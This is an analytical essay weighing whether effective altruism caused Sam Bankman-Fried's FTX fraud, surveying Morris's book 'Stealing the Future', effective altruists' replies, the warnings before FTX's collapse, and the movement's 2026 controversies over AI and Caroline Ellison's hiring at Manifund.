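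Bankman-Fried's lawyer, Marc Mukasey, put the point more clearly. He told the court that Bankman-Fried made decisions with "math in his head" and wanted to do the most good in the world, Axios reported in *It haunts me every day* (2024). The prosecutor Nicolas Roos replied that, in that case, Bankman-Fried would do it again whenever he thought the math justified it. Mukasey's argument for leniency was close to the accusation Morris makes.

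Judge Kaplan rejected the claim that Bankman-Fried had acted altruistically. He said Bankman-Fried wanted political influence, and Fortune (2024) noted that he had spent over $93 million on political donations. Kaplan accepted that Bankman-Fried thought in terms of expected value, but said this could just as well be called cost-benefit analysis. In a longer passage quoted in Coinage's *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years*, the judge described him as weighing "the cost of getting caught", discounted by its probability, against the gain from getting away with it.

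Calculating expected value does not require concern for anyone else. Zack Guzmán, the Coinage journalist, recalled that in their last conversation Bankman-Fried, then under house arrest, talked about the expected value of going to trial compared with a hypothetical plea deal. He thought this way even when only his own future was at stake. But traders routinely calculate expected values, and he had worked at the trading firm Jane Street, so the habit does not show that effective altruism led him to steal.

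The movement's practical help to Bankman-Fried is easier to establish. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, drawing on Lewis's book, reported that all of Alameda's first investors and employees were effective altruists. Cryptocurrency is easy to steal, so Bankman-Fried needed people he could trust, and the movement supplied them. Without their money and labour, Alameda might never have got going. Effective altruism is therefore part of the history of the fraud, but this doesn't explain why Bankman-Fried later took his customers' money.

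### Was effective altruism a cover?

If Bankman-Fried was only pretending to believe in his causes, one would expect him to be cynical about them in private, to give mainly where it helped him, and to drop them once they stopped being useful.

There is some evidence that Bankman-Fried was cynical. Shortly after the bankruptcy, he told the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper that much of his public talk about ethics had been a game people play to be liked. But a convinced utilitarian might say the same if he thought most conventional ethics was for show and only consequences mattered.

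His early giving is harder to explain as pretence. Lewis reported that Alameda donated roughly $1.5 million to effective altruist causes in 2018, after paying its investors, staff and taxes out of about $30 million in trading profits. Alameda was short of capital and borrowing at very high interest rates, so giving money away was expensive. The donations may have reassured its effective altruist investors, but there were surely cheaper ways to do that.

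Beck puts more weight on how readily Bankman-Fried changed his politics. As a billionaire, he gave mostly to causes aligned with the Democratic Party. On 29 January 2026 an 11-post thread titled "Why I became a Republican in 2022" appeared on his X account, followed on 12 February by praise for President Trump for welcoming cryptocurrency companies back to America. He had passed earlier messages to an intermediary by prison phone. Reports soon confirmed that he was lobbying Trump for a pardon, months before he formally applied in June.

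In late 2025 his mother also took up his case in public, writing a 64-page criticism of the prosecution in which she presented herself as a lawyer as well as a parent. The blogger at KHIT Blog, who was reading Morris's book at the time, leaned towards thinking that this too was aimed at a pardon. But her arguments concern the trial record, and a parent who believed her son innocent could have written them without seeking a pardon.

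Beck concludes from the posts that Bankman-Fried seems willing to "contort his beliefs" for a pardon, so effective altruism may also have been "a convenient facade". The posts are good evidence that he says what is useful to him. They are weaker evidence of what he believed in 2022, because a prisoner due for release in 2044 has a much stronger reason to flatter the president than a billionaire did. Effective altruism also doesn't require support for either party, and a sincere utilitarian in prison might decide that praising Trump would have the best consequences.

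Moreover, Verdict (2023), Justia's legal commentary site, suggested that Bankman-Fried might have been both an altruist and a crook, and compared him to Robin Hood. Even if his philanthropy was sincere, it could have helped disguise his fraud, because investors and journalists would have found it just as reassuring. Morris's claim that effective altruism helped Bankman-Fried win public trust is therefore much easier to defend than any claim that he was faking his beliefs.

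### Would he have done it anyway?

Evidence that Bankman-Fried was similarly dishonest before he discovered effective altruism would support this explanation. Kaplan said the game of weighing risks against gains "started at least as early as Jane Street" and called it "his nature". But Bankman-Fried went to Jane Street after MacAskill had advised him to earn money and give it away, so his conduct there cannot show what he was like beforehand.

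Beck suggests that an addictive gambling personality may have driven Bankman-Fried at least as much as his beliefs did. Morris gives this view some support in his draft of chapter 2, where he calls Bankman-Fried "a born gambler, and not much else". If he was born a gambler, his appetite for risk came before his philosophy, and effective altruism gave him a respectable reason to indulge it.

Beck also compares Bankman-Fried to Elizabeth Holmes, who is serving an 11-year sentence for fraud at Theranos, her blood-testing company. Holmes was not an effective altruist, but she too believed that pretending to have succeeded would eventually produce a breakthrough that benefited the world. Her case shows that a founder can commit this kind of fraud without effective altruism, but the movement could still have influenced Bankman-Fried.

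Morris could reply that Holmes shared the older faith in technology he calls techno-utopianism. But this reply would make effective altruism less important to his explanation, and the same faith is common among founders who have never defrauded anyone. Holmes has also used intermediaries to post conservative messages from prison, so Bankman-Fried's change of politics may owe more to his situation than to his particular beliefs.

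In the introduction to a podcast episode, Defector's *We're Still Living In The World Sam Bankman-Fried Made* (2026) emphasised opportunity, calling Sam Bankman-Fried above all "a creature of the Covid economy", when people had cash, little to do and a growing taste for gambling. This helps explain how FTX became so valuable so quickly, but not the theft, because many other people made money from the same boom without taking their customers' deposits.

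MacAskill has blamed the crime on hubris. Netflix's drama about FTX presents a toxic romance as the cause, an explanation that Berman (2026), in *'The Altruists' Review*, called bizarre. Nobody can test what Bankman-Fried would have done if he had never had lunch with MacAskill. The evidence best fits the view that he already liked to gamble, had unusual access to other people's money, and had one less reason to leave it alone because of his utilitarianism. On that reading, the ideas contributed to the crime, but Beck is right that Morris has not shown they were the main cause.

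### Can a sociopath be a true believer?

Morris combines these explanations of Bankman-Fried. In his May 2024 post, he treated effective altruism as both a disguise for a sociopath and an influence on him, writing that the man and the ideas "amplify and enable one another's worst impulses".

The two claims are compatible if someone can believe an argument without caring about the people it concerns. A person without ordinary moral feelings could accept that saving more lives is better, much as he might accept a theorem. He might even rely on such arguments more than other people do, because he would not feel the guilt that could make him doubt them when they led to terrible conclusions. He could believe in effective altruism and still enjoy the power and admiration it brought him.

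This account is plausible, but it creates a problem for the rest of the book. If the ideas were dangerous because Bankman-Fried had no conscience, they should be much less dangerous to people who have one, which would explain why so many effective altruists accepted similar arguments and stole nothing. Morris describes Bankman-Fried in the opening pages as "perhaps uniquely vulnerable" to these ideas, then raises the possibility that their wider influence could produce similar results on a much larger scale. But the more unusual Bankman-Fried was, the less we can learn from his case about how the same ideas will affect other people. Morris could answer that wealth and power attract people like Bankman-Fried, but he would need evidence about those people too.

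### Three factual claims in the drafts

Three statements in the draft of chapter 2 also need checking. Beck, Lowenstein and KHIT Blog quote none of them from the finished book, so they are grounds for criticising the draft but not necessarily the published text.

Morris misdescribed the position of FTX's customers when he called the withdrawals a margin call. The customers had not agreed to lend Bankman-Fried their deposits, and Morris says earlier in the same draft that FTX had agreed to hold the money in custody for them. He meant to reject Bankman-Fried's description of the collapse as a bank run, but both comparisons imply that FTX was entitled to use the money. One reader commented under the post that calling the withdrawals a margin call "legitimizes a bit what SBF did".

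He also wrote that in 2003 Nick Bostrom "first laid out" the hypothesis that AI would destroy humanity. Bostrom did publish the paperclip example that year, but the idea is older. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design machines better than itself would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to remain under control. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge listed human extinction as a possible result of superhuman intelligence. The mistake is small, but it bears on Morris's suggestion that the fear came mainly from science fiction, because it leaves out Good, who had reasoned his way to the problem of control decades earlier.

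The claim that AI still did not exist "in any meaningful sense" has held up worst. It is now plainly false, since AI systems in 2026 do advanced work in mathematics, science and programming. Morris has been similarly dismissive of AI in his newsletter, *Dark Markets*. He headlined a post "AI is a Fraud" in September 2025, six weeks before the book came out, and has advertised the newsletter as a guide to a world where "the machines are even stupider than the rest of us".

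This progress means Morris can no longer dismiss the forecasts of extinction he was attacking on the ground that the technology isn't real, but it does not prove them. Arc reported that Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5%, and that Nate Soares, his co-author on a book about the danger, puts it above 95%. Those figures depend on whether very capable systems would pursue goals that harm people and whether anyone could stop them, and a system's excellence at mathematics doesn't settle either question.

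## Replies from effective altruists, 2022 to 2026

No leading effective altruist seems to have answered *Stealing the Future* in public. MacAskill, one of the people Morris criticises most, has said a good deal about FTX, but mainly in 2022 and 2024, before the book came out. The existing replies therefore respond to other critics who made the same charges, and they don't address Morris's step-by-step account of how the ideas influenced Bankman-Fried.

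### Condemnation and concession

Effective altruists condemned Bankman-Fried within days of the bankruptcy. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote that "No plausible ethics permits" someone to lose money trading and then gamble with other people's money to win it back, according to Blockworks' *Ineffective Altruist*. The staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned together, and MacAskill resigned as an unpaid adviser to it. If the people at FTX had committed fraud, he wrote, "they entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He also noted that he and other leading effective altruists had previously warned against reasoning that the ends justify the means.

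This is a good answer to the claim that effective altruism teaches people to steal, but Morris argues that its habits of thought made stealing easier to excuse. A movement can have that effect on some of its members even if its books forbid fraud. MacAskill partly accepted this at the time, writing that he had considered worries about the misuse of the movement's ideas speculative and "was probably wrong".

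Dustin Moskovitz conceded more. He co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his fortune pays for much of the movement's grant-making. He wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or "provided a convenient rationalization" for it, and added, "Either is bad." The second possibility is very close to what Morris says in the finished book. But Moskovitz was reacting to the news and had no special knowledge of Bankman-Fried's motives, so his concession doesn't help show what caused the crime.

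Ryan Carey, an effective altruist, later made a fuller case against the movement in a comment on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Carey thought effective altruism had contributed people, money, good publicity and ideology to the fraud. Most of FTX's leaders were effective altruists, and Bankman-Fried's giving and apparent frugality served as cover. Carey called Bankman-Fried's professed views "an extremist variant of EA" and recalled that about a decade earlier Bankman-Fried had argued on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, that stealing was not wrong in principle.

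That last detail supports Morris's argument, because it suggests that Bankman-Fried had questioned the rule against theft long before he had any customers. But this questioning, like the views Ellison described at the trial, is utilitarian and need not have come from effective altruism.

Carey also wrote that effective altruists make up about a millionth of the world's population yet had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history. That percentage depends on how long the list of frauds is, since a single fraud is more than 10% of any list with fewer than ten entries. He mentioned several smaller cryptocurrency crimes in and around the movement, which would be better evidence if someone compared them with the record of other young people working in cryptocurrency.

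Another commenter, Denis, wanted effective altruists to stop their public soul-searching and present the movement as one of Bankman-Fried's victims. A third, Jason, replied that outsiders would not see the movement as a victim just because effective altruists kept saying it was one.

### The warnings about Bankman-Fried

Morris's charge that the movement's leaders ignored warnings goes back to a March 2023 report in Time magazine, which he summarized that month in CoinDesk's *How Effective Altruism Power Brokers Helped Make Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023). According to his summary, four of Alameda's managers called a meeting in April 2018 and offered to buy Bankman-Fried out. In their documents, they accused him of "gross negligence" and "misreporting numbers". He had also broken a deal to share ownership of the firm and registered himself as its sole owner. He stayed, and the four managers left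 along with about half the staff.

Time reported that three leading effective altruists had heard warnings: MacAskill; Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; and Nick Beckstead, who later headed the Future Fund. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, said that MacAskill had "basically threatened" those who raised concerns. Morris concluded that the three men seemed to have played a "direct and key role" in enabling the fraud and to have been "well aware" that Bankman-Fried's moral stance was a sham. He called MacAskill's continued presence at Oxford a blemish on academic philosophy.

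The column goes further than its evidence supports. FTX did not exist in April 2018, so nobody could have warned MacAskill then about its customers' deposits. Someone could also have heard complaints about Bankman-Fried without knowing that his principles were fake, and Morris acknowledged that the three may not have known the details of what he did.

In the 2024 post, MacAskill wrote that he had no part in the dispute at Alameda and heard about it only afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with Time's report that he knew of the plan to remove Bankman-Fried. MacAskill recalled that people who left had described Bankman-Fried as reckless, bad at managing conflict and unwilling to accept a lower return when he could double down. At the time, Bankman-Fried sat on the board of the American arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill asked an investor closely involved in the dispute,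 who saw no need to remove him from the board. Bankman-Fried stepped down in 2019.

MacAskill gave several reasons why the dispute had not stopped him from advising the Future Fund. The same investor had kept money in Alameda, though less than before. The people who left had predicted that the firm would fail, but it and FTX had made Bankman-Fried a billionaire. In 2022, some of them advised the Future Fund, took its grants or traded on FTX. One of the most hostile later told MacAskill that the collapse had surprised them as much as anyone. MacAskill showed a draft of this account to several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment, and they told him it was accurate.

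A commenter called huw thought the behaviour of the former staff proved nothing, because staying close to FTX gave them access to its money. This objection is fair for the grants and advisory roles, but weaker for people who kept their own savings on the exchange, since they stood to lose them.

MacAskill remembered complaints about management and risk, but Time had quoted a document saying that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". Jason cited this line in a comment on MacAskill's post, though he acknowledged that Time had not specified which allegations reached the movement's leaders. He also saw a sign of fraud in a former employee's complaint that Alameda kept all its capital in "one pool". David Manheim replied that firms trading their own money normally do this.

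More specific worries circulated later. Jonas V, another commenter, checked his records and found that in November 2021 he had put the risk of FTX losing customers' funds at 10% a year. He was thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud, and by March 2022 he had lowered the figure to 5%. He also knew of warnings that FTX was spending recklessly and propping up the price of its own tokens. He passed several of these concerns to someone who had forgotten most of them when he asked later. He thought they may never have reached MacAskill, partly because people saw MacAskill as a supporter of Bankman-Fried. Jonas V lost some of his own savings in the bankruptcy. His account suggests that nobody in the community connected the warnings and that people hesitated to share bad news about a major donor, which is a serious failing but not the cover-up Morris described in 2023.

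Shortly after FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with the exchange. Halperin (2023), a former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, said his team had reviewed tens of thousands of documents and interviewed dozens of witnesses. They found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the criminal fraud. The charity did not publish the full findings, citing witness confidentiality and legal privilege.

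This clears the leaders of the worst suspicion but does little to answer Morris's charge, because someone can overlook signs of dishonesty without knowing of a crime. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the charity's board, wrote that some of the movement's leaders had ignored warning signs. She called for an outside investigation with public results in a statement quoted in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership...*.

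The first investigation also delayed MacAskill's explanation. By March 2023 he had a blog post ready, but the Mintz lawyers feared it would influence other witnesses. MacAskill recalled them saying, in effect, that they might resign if he published it. He finally discussed FTX on two podcasts in the spring of 2024.

### Alice Crary and the charge of injustice

Morris complains that effective altruists never asked why one rich man should decide how to spend so much money. The philosopher Alice Crary broadens this complaint in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. She accepts the usual criticism that the movement indulged its donors and asked too little about where their wealth came from, but calls it "desperately incomplete". She blames the movement's method of trying to compare well-being from a neutral standpoint, detached from any particular place or history. She argues that nobody can recognise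 an injustice from that standpoint, because seeing that one group has wronged another requires knowing what happened between them. The movement therefore favours measurable programmes such as bed nets over campaigns to change the institutions that keep people poor.

Some effective altruists reply that their principles allow them to support political movements if those do the most good. Crary rejects this answer because working out which movements do the most good would still rely on the method she thinks fails to detect injustice.

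Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends effective altruism, had already reviewed a collection of essays criticizing the movement that Crary co-edited. In *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, Chappell (2023) compared the book to Frédéric Bastiat's satire in which candlemakers petition the government to block out the sun. He argued that any change will harm somebody, and that the essays mostly recounted harms to social justice activists.

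After Crary debated Peter Singer, Chappell asked her, in Morris's paraphrase, whether she worried that her "derisive" comments might indirectly kill children the movement's programmes were helping. Morris called the question "frankly offensive" and a sign of what was "diseased" about effective altruism. He also thought it proved Crary's point, because it was derisive about attempts to change society.

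An effective altruist who defended the movement on the EA Forum described the question more mildly, as asking how Crary's criticism might be "most wrong and dangerous". That version is reasonable, because Crary says effective altruism causes harm by drawing money away from better causes, and the same reasoning applies to criticism that draws money away from bed nets. Her argument about method still needs a separate reply, though, and Morris's anger is not an answer to the question.

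The same post, *Alice Crary's Bad Criticisms Of Effective Altruism*, responds to the argument about method by saying that every way of choosing a charity leaves something out, and that giving by instinct leaves out far more than a careful trial does. Effective altruists had also funded political work, including criminal justice reform, until they judged other causes more effective. Even if Crary were right about their priorities, the post argues, they should change those priorities rather than abandon a movement that, by its count, has saved about 200,000 lives.

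The post adds an analogy with the Red Cross, whose Christian founders probably believed that many decent people would go to hell, although nobody holds this against its work. This is a reasonable reply to Crary, who attacks the movement's philosophy more than its projects, but a weaker one to Morris, who says that the philosophy contributed to a particular harmful act. One forum reader said the post attacked a straw man, and another objected that longtermists had already done harm, citing Bankman-Fried's spending on congressional elections.

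### TESCREAL and the problem of lumping

Morris took much of his case for grouping these movements from Torres and Gebru's acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope humanity will spread into space and create new kinds of minds, while singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.

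The best-known objection is Brennan's essay *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan concedes that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cost lives, but both assume that AI will shape the future and that human minds are nothing special. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. But Brennan argues that people can share these assumptions without following the same creed. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

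Morris's concept of techno-utopianism is open to the same objection. Even if Altman and Yudkowsky picture AI in similar ways, they may not share the belief that Morris thinks mattered at FTX, that a good enough future excuses harm now.

Brennan also defends the movements' strange thought experiments, arguing that moral philosophers have always invented repugnant cases to test their principles and that hardly anyone acts on them. Effective altruists call refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion "getting off the crazy train". Brennan writes that human reasoning is unreliable, so a person who calculates that genocide would be justified has almost certainly made a mistake.

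Bankman-Fried followed the theory far enough to accept Cowen's bet on two Earths. Brennan points out that effective altruists universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud and that every large movement has members who do evil things. But Brennan also admits that it is hard to find a principled point at which to stop following the theory, and that people who have stopped tend to change the subject when asked how they chose that point. If so, judgement rather than theory holds most effective altruists back, and the theory offers little protection against a member whose judgement is bad. Morris could make this argument without treating the seven movements as one.

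### What the organisations changed

Effective Ventures agreed to pay the FTX bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, which was everything it had received from FTX, according to Longterm Wiki. It tightened its financial controls and donor checks. It also decided to split the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can into separate legal bodies, so that a crisis at one would be less likely to harm the others. Zachary Robinson, who ran the American charity, acknowledged in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that some people felt "confused, abandoned, or betrayed" by the movement's leaders.

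These changes mostly concern money and management. They would make it harder for another donor to embarrass the movement, but they don't address the question Morris raises about its ideas. An EA Forum post, *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to...*, argues that after Mintz's inquiry the movement still needed a second one, into whether it had indirectly contributed to the crime, and that nobody had carried one out.

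### The argument in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, both the right and the left were attacking effective altruists, mostly over artificial intelligence. The Department of Defense had set off a public quarrel with a post declaring "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", according to *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), a critical article in The New Republic. A White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", mocking its interest in animal welfare. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for demands to regulate AI, according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026), an AFP report.

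The critics on the right mainly object that effective altruists want too much caution about AI, while Morris objects that they helped to build it. Both can point to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, was an early figure in the movement but now distances himself from it. Karnofsky, one of the three men Morris accused in 2023, works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

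Robinson, now head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misread them and that its members should explain them better. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even if its story sometimes went untold. Shanil Wijesinghe, a participant at the movement's October conference in New York, called it "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". Like Brennan, he objected to people treating it as a single bloc.

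Critics on the left concentrate on money. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis calculates that the movement's dominant funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. Davis thinks much of the AI money supports a small circle of researchers and conferences, much as Morris complained that the Future Fund paid for the movement's own institutions. Robinson told AFP that global health had received far more than AI for many years. Davis and Robinson could both be right, since Davis counts one funder's grants in one year and Robinson was talking about the whole movement over a longer period.

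FTX came back into the argument on 19 November, because Anthropic's shares began trading and Netflix released *The Altruists*, its drama about Bankman-Fried and Ellison. Schager's *This Crypto-Bro Nightmare Is Your Next Netflix Obsession* (2026), in The Daily Beast, called the series a brutal takedown of the couple. The next day, Mental Floss' *What Is Effective Altruism?* (2026) introduced the movement to its readers as the philosophy that "shaped" FTX's founder. This popular explainer presents as background a link that Morris set out to prove in his book.

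In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, a commentary in Fortune, the development economist Scharpf (2026) writes that Bankman-Fried used effective altruism to justify a fraudulent business. Scharpf also writes that Anthropic's founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, are selling a technology they describe in their own prospectus as a possible threat to humanity. The conclusion resembles Morris's, but the reasoning is partly the opposite. Morris distrusts the movement's urge to measure everything, whereas Scharpf thinks measuring what aid achieves is sound science, for which Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee won a Nobel Prize, and accuses effective altruists of taking credit for it.

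Neither Scharpf nor AFP mentions Morris, and his book seems to have had little influence on this round of the argument. Torres, whose ideas Morris borrowed, has been more prominent. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) wrote that the movement had "produced" Bankman-Fried and warned that Anthropic's IPO would bring the movement billions more dollars.

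Effective altruists disagreed over how to treat the people responsible for FTX. On 11 September Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, announced that it had hired Caroline Ellison, who had served her prison sentence. She had been working there since July under the name "Carol". In the announcement, *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), Austin Chen apologised for the pseudonym but defended the hire. He wrote that he believed in redemption, that Ellison had already built a tool that found several misrecorded transactions, and that he felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had given his earlier company its first money. Chen had lost money on FTX himself. Ellison wrote that she was "deeply sorry" and understood why people might not want to work with her.

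Cate Hall replied under the post that the decision showed "truly terrible judgment" and would hurt other effective altruist organisations. Another reader noticed that most of Chen's reasons were personal and asked whether he had considered any other candidates. Chen had invited people to inspect Manifund's code and finances, which is more openness than FTX offered its customers. But Manifund handles other people's money, and he had let its donors and users deal with Ellison for two months without knowing who she was.
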